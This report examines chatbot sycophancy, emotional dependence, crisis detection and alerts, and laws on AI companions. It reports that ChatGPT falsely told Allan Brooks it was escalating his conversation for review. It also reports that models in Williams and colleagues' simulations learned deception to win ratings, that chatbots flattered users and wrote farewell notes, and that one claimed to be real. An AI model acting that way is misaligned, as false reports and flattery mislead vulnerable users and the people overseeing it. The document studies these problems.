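*Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) looked for Tronto's values in 18 studies of humanoid robots in care homes. The studies covered 12 kinds of robot and reported the experiences of residents and carers.

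The robots were poor at recognising what residents needed. One resident told a robot he was worried that a nurse had given him the wrong dose of medicine, and its answer dismissed his concern. Another talked about traumatic memories while a robot played songs, and the robot kept playing the music that made her sad. Carers often had to step in. When a robot's wrong answers confused residents, one carer answered the questions instead and switched the robot to music.

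Using robots took time that carers seldom had. Activities with a robot called Zora needed two carers, one to operate it and one to look after the residents. Some carers described another robot as one more patient with dementia. Robots did help with some tasks, and carers were less tired when one monitored residents at night. But when a robot led walks for people with dementia, carers had to keep to a fixed route and speed.

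Yuan and colleagues conclude that designers should:

- consider carers' needs as well as residents'
- compare a robot's costs with those of simpler devices, such as a CD player
- give robots only the tasks that suit them
- keep improving robots after they arrive.

These principles are untested and do not cover deception or privacy. The robots also predate today's language models, which would handle many of those conversations better. The lesson about carers' time still applies, because a robot can pass difficult situations to a human only if one is available.

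### Robots that learn each patient's values

In *The Ethics of Inherent Trust in Care Robots for the Elderly*, Poulsen, Burmeister and Kreps argue that designers should not settle every conflict between values in advance, because patients differ and change their minds. They propose a robot that ranks each patient's values and considers the highest-ranked first when choosing what to do. It updates the ranking by asking the patient or a guardian, listening to what they say, consulting other carers and checking its own interpretation. The robot can reorder values such as privacy and independence, but designers fix how it protects safety and wellbeing.

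The robot is hypothetical. Poulsen and colleagues surveyed 102 people online about a version that delivers medicine, but only 12 of them were older people. Ten of the 12 wanted to be able to change how it made decisions, and the other two were undecided. Yet about a third of the 12 would have trusted it without understanding its decisions, compared with 16% of people under 50. The researchers suggest that some older people may be desperate for any care they can get. But a third of 12 is four people, so the difference may be due to chance.

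Such a robot could learn harmful priorities as easily as good ones. Louis, who hides his falls, keeps saying he doesn't want people rushing round. The robot might rank his privacy highly and stop reporting his falls, unless its designers had classed falls as a safety matter, which they probably would. Marie's case is harder because fetching her a single drink does no harm. The robot would learn that she values comfort and fetch every drink. It might never face a decision that seemed to affect her safety, even if she became too weak to reach the kitchen. To prevent this, designers would have to make it track her walking over months, or give real weight to what her nurse says. A robot that learned only from its owner's reactions would have the same problem as a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings.

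### Changing what training rewards

A chatbot developer can try to correct those ratings. In the earlier example, a reply agreeing with a false belief got a reward 0.41 points higher than a reply correcting it, so strong training (β = 5) made agreement much more common. If the developer subtracts 0.41 points from every agreeing reply, the two rewards become equal and agreement stays at 50%.

But the developer doesn't know which users are wrong, so the penalty also applies when they are right. Suppose a user correctly remembers the maximum dose of a drug, and raters who don't know the answer choose agreement and correction equally often. Starting again from 50%, training with the penalty gives:

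chance of agreeing with the correct user = 1 / (1 + e^(5 × 0.41)) ≈ 0.11

The chatbot would now contradict her 89% of the time.

Better-informed raters reduce the need for such a penalty. For its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies to mental health prompts and rate the safety of its models' replies. A psychiatrist is more likely than a manic user to notice that an enthusiastic reply is dangerous. But clinicians often disagree, and developers can't afford to have them judge every conversation about a marriage or a diet. Cheaper methods, such as adding safety examples or filtering out bad conversations, had limited success in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

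### Making models less sycophantic

Researchers can also reduce sycophancy by adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs, as Kirk and colleagues did to vary how much a chatbot sought a relationship. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports a test on 300 questions held back for testing. Adjusting the activity while the model read the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour, and adjusting it while the model wrote its answer closed 21.0%. Doing both closed 74.9%, almost the sum of the two, which suggests that each adjustment removed a different part of the problem. The adjustments differed in more than timing, so the test does not show that timing explains why one closed more of the gap.

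*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing sycophancy by suppressing the user's influence can make a model less reliable, because it may no longer revise its answers when the user is right. For example, a woman may tell a chatbot that the painkiller it recommends once gave her a rash. The chatbot depends on her for this information, but if it was trained to resist pressure, it might repeat its advice. Tests should therefore measure how often a model accepts correct information from users as well as how often it accepts their mistakes.

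When a user describes a quarrel, a chatbot can help without deciding who is right if it asks what the other person would say. The flattering chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment seldom did this. The question leaves the user free to reach her own conclusion and does little harm if she was right. But the experiment didn't test it separately from the rest of the chatbot's behaviour, so its effect is unknown. It could also be the wrong question for a woman whose husband hits her, since she may already spend too much time considering his side.

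### How much have replies to people in crisis improved?

To measure the effect of its October 2025 update, OpenAI estimated how much less often replies in real conversations broke its guidelines, used an automated system to score replies to difficult test conversations, and asked clinicians to compare the new model's replies with GPT-4o's.

| Subject of conversation | Estimated fall in bad replies, real use | Automated score, before and after | Fall in bad replies, clinicians' ratings |
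|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The improvement was larger in the automated test than in the clinicians' assessment. For psychosis and mania, the share of bad replies in the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. The first two columns of results compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, while the last compares it with GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an independent audit, found GPT-4o more sycophantic and more likely to reinforce delusions than GPT-5, so comparing the update with GPT-4o should have made the improvement look larger. One explanation for the gap is that OpenAI used the same written guidelines to teach the model and to score it.

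According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. The error rates therefore don't apply to ordinary conversations. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates progress, since almost any new model will do better than the old one on a test made from the old one's failures.

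The best independent evidence comes from a much larger test that Transluce, a nonprofit, published in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped to define. Older models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations. The newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36% and almost never endorsed suicide. A user's risk still depends heavily on which model they use.

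The newer models did worse when users presented their situation as a practical task. Some wrote stories about suicide even when details suggested that the user meant themselves, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that replies increasingly mix helpful and harmful content, so a chatbot may recommend seeking support and then supply a farewell note in the same reply.

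The two independent projects differ on how much the chat app matters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between models in the app and the same models used through the programming interface, which is how most testers reach them. Transluce, which had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with sources of help. Both findings could be true if the apps make some replies better and others worse.

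The problem also extends beyond emergencies to everyday stress and difficult relationships, where flattery is harder to recognise as a danger. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) announced a test, developed with more than 80 mental health professionals, that covers these situations as well as emergencies.

### Detecting a crisis and telling another person

A chatbot could respond well and still leave a suicidal user alone with a telephone number. Some systems therefore try to detect a crisis and alert someone. The difficulty is that crises are rare, so even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 in every million. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

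correct alerts = 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350

false alerts = 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

share of alerts that are correct = 1,350 / 11,335 ≈ 12%

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise this share to 57% if the detector still caught as many people, but a stricter detector usually misses more people. The right balance depends on what the system does after an alert. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it causes brief annoyance. Sending an unnecessary message to his mother could make him less willing to confide in anyone, so the system should have stronger evidence before doing that.

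OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a system that takes some of these precautions. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team reviews the case before any alert goes out. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI aims to review cases in under an hour, and that the alert mentions self-harm but contains no transcript. OpenAI concedes in Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

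The system lets users choose their own contact, which limits whom it can protect. Someone with no close friends or relatives has nobody to nominate, and a man who thinks his family is spying on him is unlikely to choose a relative. Because the system responds to self-harm, it may also fail to react to a delusion or a plan to hurt somebody else.

Human review is hard to provide at ChatGPT's scale. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 10 million false alerts a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Alerts can also fail altogether. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes such failures in safeguards meant for teenagers. In the same month,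 the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026).

A chatbot can make things worse by falsely saying that it has involved someone else, because a user who believes it might stop looking for help. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between Allan Brooks and ChatGPT, which had encouraged him to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review.

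### Developers' written rules on flattery

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave and why. It tells Claude not to be sycophantic or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

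OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, says that the assistant should help users instead of flattering them or always agreeing with them. OpenAI revised it in 2025 to say more explicitly that models should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

The companies largely agree about flattery. The constitution relies more on a general test of the user's long-term interest, asking what they would endorse on reflection, while the Model Spec revisions name particular dangers. The general test could cover harms that nobody listed, such as Marie's gradual loss of strength, but the model has to guess the answer. It is easier to check whether a model has affirmed a delusion.

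Neither document helps unless training makes models follow it in unfamiliar situations, and Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its results in separate audits. This work wasn't specifically about flattering vulnerable users, but Transluce found a similar pattern in models that had learned to respond well to an obvious crisis, which were less reliable when the same crisis appeared in a request for a story.

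### What friction costs

People tend to like a system less when it resists them. Cheng and colleagues found that a critical chatbot left people more willing to make amends but less inclined to use it again. This is good evidence that resistance can improve people's intentions while lowering their ratings of the system.

Gentler disagreement may put off fewer users. Nearly half the people who tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots preferred the neutral or the challenging one to the flattering one. Since people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments mainly enjoyed the validation, a chatbot might keep much of its appeal by acknowledging someone's feelings while giving them unwelcome facts. OpenAI's example of a reply to a user who prefers AI to people takes this approach. The chatbot thanks the user and says it wants to add to the good things people provide, not replace them. It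 then asks why talking to it feels easier, which may help the user think but also keeps the conversation going.

Losing users is a more serious problem than low ratings, because those who leave may switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. A reply that is slightly too soft could protect more people than an ideal one that drives them away. To find the best compromise, developers need to know what happens to users who leave, as well as how users rate replies.

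Cautious chatbots can also fail to answer questions, as they did when upset users asked medical questions in Shi and colleagues' tests. A lonely person who mentions her sadness and gets a lecture and a helpline number may conclude that she shouldn't have mentioned it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* recommends adapting a chatbot's behaviour to the context instead of eliminating sycophancy, partly because vulnerable people may need emotional support.

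Competent adults may also object when a chatbot interferes with their choices. A healthy man of 50 who wants to fast for three days may know the risks and not need a chatbot's permission. If it mentions the main danger once and then helps him fast as safely as possible, he loses very little freedom. Refusing, or repeating the warning in every reply, is much harder to justify. Stronger resistance makes more sense when the harm would be hard to undo, when it would fall on someone else, or when the user's judgment seems impaired. A chatbot will sometimes misjudge these conditions, so it should usually ask a question before it refuses.

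### One request, two replies

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man with bipolar disorder tells a general-purpose assistant at three in the morning that he has hardly slept since Sunday, has never felt better and has stopped taking his lithium. His sister keeps urging him to ring his psychiatrist. He wants the assistant to write her a message telling her to stay out of his life.

An assistant designed to maximise approval congratulates him on trusting his instincts. It agrees that his sister sounds controlling and writes her a firm, well-worded message, which he sends. He gives the reply a thumbs-up. A few days later he may be severely manic, and his sister, who was the person most likely to notice, has stopped calling.

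An assistant that uses the measures above acknowledges that he is tired of being told what to do. It tells him that feeling wonderful on very little sleep can be an early sign of mania, and that stopping lithium suddenly makes a relapse more likely. It asks whether his psychiatrist knows he has stopped and what his sister has noticed. It tells him it won't help him cut her off tonight, but offers to write a message saying he is annoyed with her and will ring the psychiatrist in the morning. It also gives him the number of an out-of-hours medical service. An alert like OpenAI's would probably not go out, because he hasn't mentioned harming himself.

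He might answer that his psychiatrist saw him yesterday and stopped the lithium because it was damaging his kidneys. The assistant could then ask what the psychiatrist said about his lack of sleep, and would have less reason to withhold the message. More likely, he would be irritated, give the reply a thumbs-down and try another chatbot. He might be grateful for the reply a month later, but a developer training on user ratings would have only the thumbs-down.

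## Limiting attachment by design and by law

Refusing harmful requests does little to prevent dependence, which can develop over months of conversations without a single alarming message. Measures against attachment therefore have to change ordinary use, for example how long a session lasts or what the chatbot claims to be. Each measure should interrupt a particular step towards dependence, but few have been properly tested.

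### Reminders that the system is not a person

Reminders that a chatbot is an AI are meant to stop users from treating it as someone who cares about them. They work best on people who have forgotten that they are talking to an AI, but most users know this. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study had signed up to talk to an AI and still grew attached to its relationship-seeking versions. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner identifying the chatbot as AI made no measurable difference, although the experiment was about flattery rather than attachment.

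Thongbue Wongbandue's chatbot came with such a notice but kept telling him it was real. A ban on that claim would probably have helped him more than a second notice. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Washington State will require providers to prevent chatbots from making such claims to any user from 2027, while several other states require this only for minors.

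Reminders that a companion is a program may also hurt users. A man with nobody else to talk to may already know this, and may not want to hear it again just after telling the companion about his wife's death. Replika users' grief when the company removed erotic role play shows that people can suffer when a companion suddenly changes, although a notice is a much smaller change. No experiment appears to have measured how people who are severely isolated react to repeated reminders. Developers could reduce the risk by showing the notice outside the conversation, so that it doesn't come from the character.

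### Breaks and time limits

Breaks and time limits are meant to keep a habit from replacing time with other people. Heavier users were lonelier at the end of Fang and colleagues' trial, but if loneliness was causing the heavy use, a limit would take away some relief without addressing the loneliness. To learn whether limits help, researchers would have to assign them at random and record how people spent the freed time.

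Most legal thresholds are also high. A widow who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every evening spends 17.5 hours a week with it and never triggers a three-hour reminder. California's newest law, most of which takes effect in July 2027, is stricter for children, with limits of one hour a session and two hours a day. But the daily limit applies separately to each operator's chatbots, so a teenager who uses two companies' chatbots could talk for four hours a day.

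A hard limit could also end a conversation while a child is in crisis. The clause that sets California's limits makes no exception for this, although the law separately requires a referral to a crisis service.

### Less human-like personas

Making a chatbot less human-like should weaken the attachment itself, and this measure has the best evidence. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, the relationship-seeking versions made people more attached without improving their emotional or social health. However, the researchers used a single setting to vary the chatbot's jokes, its claims to have feelings and its interest in the user, so the trial can't show which of these a designer should remove.

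Removing all of them would also remove much of the comfort, as De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with a formal assistant suggests. A sensible compromise would be a chatbot that listens closely but doesn't claim to love or miss the user. Older people might accept this, since those in the Singapore study valued sincerity more than human-likeness, but nobody appears to have tested whether it reduces dependence.

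The case for limiting memory is weaker. Memory made no difference to liking or health in Kirk and colleagues' trial, yet it will be off by default for children under California's new law. The law also has another aim, as it requires controls to stop memory from weakening a chatbot's safety measures when users are 16 or over. The trial didn't test whether memory has that effect, and all its participants were adults.

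### Letting users leave and encouraging human contact

A chatbot that accepts a goodbye makes it easier for users to stop for the night. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues show that polite farewells shorten conversations, but not that they prevent dependence. Accepting a goodbye is still among the easiest measures to justify, because it takes away nothing users were trying to keep. Turning off notifications meant to bring users back has a similar purpose.

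Encouraging human contact is meant to stop a chatbot from displacing people. OpenAI's clinicians judged that its updated model gave better replies about emotional reliance, but the company did not report whether users then spent more time with others. Suggesting that someone ring a friend is also poor advice if they have none. Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue that conversational AI should support human systems instead of substituting for human relationships. For example, a chatbot might help a retired man write to an old colleague or find a lunch club. That would be more useful than a general suggestion to socialise, but it also needs a trial.

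### Planned endings

With a planned ending, the designer decides in advance when a system will stop keeping the user company. A recently bereaved man might have a chatbot for ten weeks, with fewer sessions towards the end and an introduction to a local group. This could prevent a source of short-term relief from becoming permanent.

No trial appears to have compared such a course with open-ended use. The Norwegian trial of the robot seal Paro is somewhat encouraging because the benefits outlasted the sessions, but it did not measure whether anyone missed the seal. The end of a course could be much harder for someone who has confided in a chatbot every night.

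Companies also need a plan for closing a service. China's rules on human-like AI services require providers to tell users about a closure in advance or, if they can't, to publish a notice promptly. The rules set no minimum notice period, so a user might get only a day's notice.

### Age limits

Age limits keep young people off a service or away from certain characters before attachment begins, but they depend on knowing users' ages. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that Californian operators will mostly receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. For users who come through a web browser, typing in a date of birth won't be enough, and proposed regulations allow facial age estimation, identity documents or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor.

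Such checks can discourage adults who want to discuss something private without showing their faces or documents. The cryptographic methods would solve much of this problem if they worked well, but a company cannot learn from any age check whether an adult is lonely or confused.

Voluntary limits are easy to undo. When Character.AI went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general warned that its restrictions on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

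### Judging a product by its users' wellbeing

All these measures work against the company's interests if it judges its product by time spent and return visits. One proposal is to judge the product by users' wellbeing instead.

Suitable questionnaires already exist. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 has five questions about mood, energy and interest in life over the past two weeks. A three-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out or feels isolated. The six-question Lubben Social Network Scale measures how many relatives and friends older people hear from, confide in and could call on for help. It is particularly useful here because it counts people, so a chatbot can't raise the score merely by improving someone's mood.

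A company might ask these questions when someone signs up, after a month, and then every three months. Asking right after a conversation would mostly measure the kind of brief relief Jessie provided.

Even a good questionnaire can give a misleading result if people drop out. Suppose 900 users score 60 out of 100 on WHO-5 and another 100 score 30:

average at the start = (900 × 60 + 100 × 30) / 1,000 = 57.0

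If half the unhappy users leave or stop answering, and nobody's wellbeing changes, the result is:

average later = (900 × 60 + 50 × 30) / 950 ≈ 58.4

A company could report an improvement in users' wellbeing without having helped anyone, for example by recruiting happier users or surveying people on the days they chose to log in. An outside body should choose the sample, follow up people who have left, and compare groups randomly assigned to different versions of the product. It should also report results separately for isolated users, because an overall average could hide their losses.

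The company would need to keep the wellbeing scores out of training. A chatbot rewarded for high scores might learn to influence people's answers, much as Williams and colleagues' models learned to get good ratings by deception. It would be safer to use the scores to decide whether to release a new version.

### What the laws require

The table compares five laws as they stood in December 2026. The first is part of the EU's AI Act, and the last is a set of government regulations.

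| Law | Groups with special protection | Main duties relevant to attachment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | People vulnerable because of age, disability, or social or economic situation | Not to exploit that vulnerability in ways that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| New York's companion law | None | Tell all users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | In force since November 2025 |
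| California's SB 243 | Known minors | Remind them every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Children under 18 | Limit time, memory, notifications, flattery and encouragement of reliance | Signed in September 2026; most duties start in July 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Minors and older people | Not to make dependence a goal; remind users every two hours; let them leave | In force since 15 July 2026 |

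The European ban is the broadest. A company can break it without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, as long as its system has that effect and the other conditions are met. But those conditions are demanding. A regulator would have to show that the system exploited a user's age or situation, and that significant harm resulted or was likely. Exploitation is difficult to show if the system treats everyone alike. It is also unclear whether loneliness alone counts as a social situation under Article 5. A loss of friends may be too gradual to count as significant harm and too hard to trace to the chatbot.

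New York's law covers adults of every age but does little about attachment. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires notices, and its *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day and notes that users themselves can't sue under the law.

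California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also requires a crisis protocol for everyone, but it requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human. This standard could leave out someone with dementia, who may be misled when a reasonable person would not be. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

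An earlier version of SB 243 came closer to regulating what companies optimise for. It would have required them to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to a California Senate committee analysis. The requirement was still in the bill when an Assembly committee later analysed it, but the enacted law omits it. A company can therefore show every required notice and still train its chatbot to maximise return visits.

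### California's new law for children

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, goes much further, but only for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill at an earlier stage, according to a California Legislature committee analysis.

Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), only a parent can relax the default limits on time, memory and notifications. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it has feelings, expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks or flattering the child disproportionately. To meet these duties, a company would have to change how its chatbot talks to children, probably through training,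 rather than just add a banner. It could still judge success by usage.

The law also requires risk assessments and independent audits, but neither requires a company to measure whether children become lonelier. The assessments cover psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable, and the audits check compliance with the law.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July. As written, the law may leave a six-month gap in which California does not require break reminders for minors.

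Tobey and colleagues count 12 state laws on AI companions, including SB 243. Three were in effect by September 2026, and nine take effect in 2027. All but New York's and Rhode Island's give minors extra protection, which generally includes measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. Their comparison describes no equivalent duties towards older adults.

### China's rules and older users

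China is the exception, although its final rules protect older people less than its draft did. The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) would have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives or other people close to them. It would also have required providers to guide older users in naming an emergency contact.

The final text (translated by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026) drops the ban on imitating older people's relatives but forbids virtual relatives and partners for minors. Providers must give older users guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. The text also encourages providers to expand into companionship for older people. The emergency contact requirement now applies generally, so providers must collect details of a guardian or emergency contact where necessary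 and alert that person if a user's life is in danger.

The dropped ban would have prevented a chatbot from posing as a confused widow's dead husband. It might also have outlawed a talking doll designed as a grandchild, even for an owner who knew what it was and enjoyed it. A narrower rule could forbid such imitation only when the user is likely to believe it.

Of the five laws, China's most directly addresses a company's aims. Providers must not make it a goal to replace social contact or induce dependence, and must not cater to users so excessively that they create emotional dependence and damage users' real relationships. But a company that trains on ratings can sincerely say its goal is satisfaction. To enforce the rule, officials would have to examine which measurements the company uses to choose between versions. The required safety assessments cover time spent and users' ages, which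 would help, but they don't explicitly cover loneliness or training rewards.

The rules also require companies to get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information from conversations, unless another law provides otherwise. This protects privacy and may keep some intimate conversations out of training, but training on users' thumbs-up ratings could still reward flattery.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but the rules themselves apply it to all continuous use. The firm thinks the rules are unlikely to cover providers based abroad. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even if someone has come to harm. A company could be fined that much in two days under New York's law. Chinese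 authorities can also shut down a service, which a large company would fear much more.

### How much would these laws help an isolated widow?

Suppose the widow who talks to her chatbot every evening is 85 and has stopped going to her card games. In New York, she would see a notice at the start of each evening's conversation. In California, she would see one only if a reasonable person would be misled. Adam's Law is meant to protect children, and would help her only if the company didn't determine users' ages and therefore had to apply those protections to everyone. In the EU, a regulator would have to prove exploitation and significant harm. In China, she would get a reminder after two hours, and a pop-up if the provider noticed signs of dependence.

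None of these laws explicitly requires the company to find out whether a user still sees other people. The Chinese rules come closest, because providers must be able to warn of excessive dependence. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise those rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and propose adding mental state. That would cover a man of 40 in a manic episode, but it would also require closer monitoring of what users confide.

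### Enforcement so far

The most prominent cases have relied on older laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are using long-standing consumer laws to police AI. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that eight states sued OpenAI for unfair and deceptive practices on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Mills's *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million fine for Replika in Italy, imposed under data protection law rather than the AI Act.

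Such cases can make companies more careful, but they are poorly suited to addressing dependence. A company that openly advertised a devoted companion might have deceived nobody, and its users might still stop seeing their friends.

### Objections to limiting attachment

Some people would lose a companion they value. A housebound man may have no other conversation that day, and telling him that his relief is temporary won't improve his evening. This is a strong reason against sudden removal and strict time limits for isolated adults, but a much weaker one against having the chatbot answer honestly about what it is or let him leave when he says goodbye. If a service must remove a companion, it should give him time and help him find other company first.

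Adults may also say that their relationships are their own business. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) finds that American laws largely leave such relationships to the user's choice and intervene in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft treated users as vulnerable and sought to protect their real relationships. The American approach is more convincing when a rule restricts the user. But many rules restrict only the company, and stopping a chatbot from inventing reasons for a user to stay doesn't make the user less free. Adults could also set their own time limits, with a delay before they can remove them. This would help someone who wants to cut down, without imposing a limit on everyone else.

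Critics can fairly say that there is little evidence for particular rules, including the three-hour reminder. This matters more for rules that place a greater burden on users. A ban on chatbots pretending to be human burdens them little and can reasonably take effect before it has been tested, while cutting someone off after an hour needs stronger evidence. The reports California requires from July 2027 won't provide that evidence, because operators must report their protocols and how many crisis referrals they made, but not what happened to the users. A company preparing for the one-hour limit could introduce it a month early for a random half of its teenage users, then compare the two groups' loneliness and time spent with friends.
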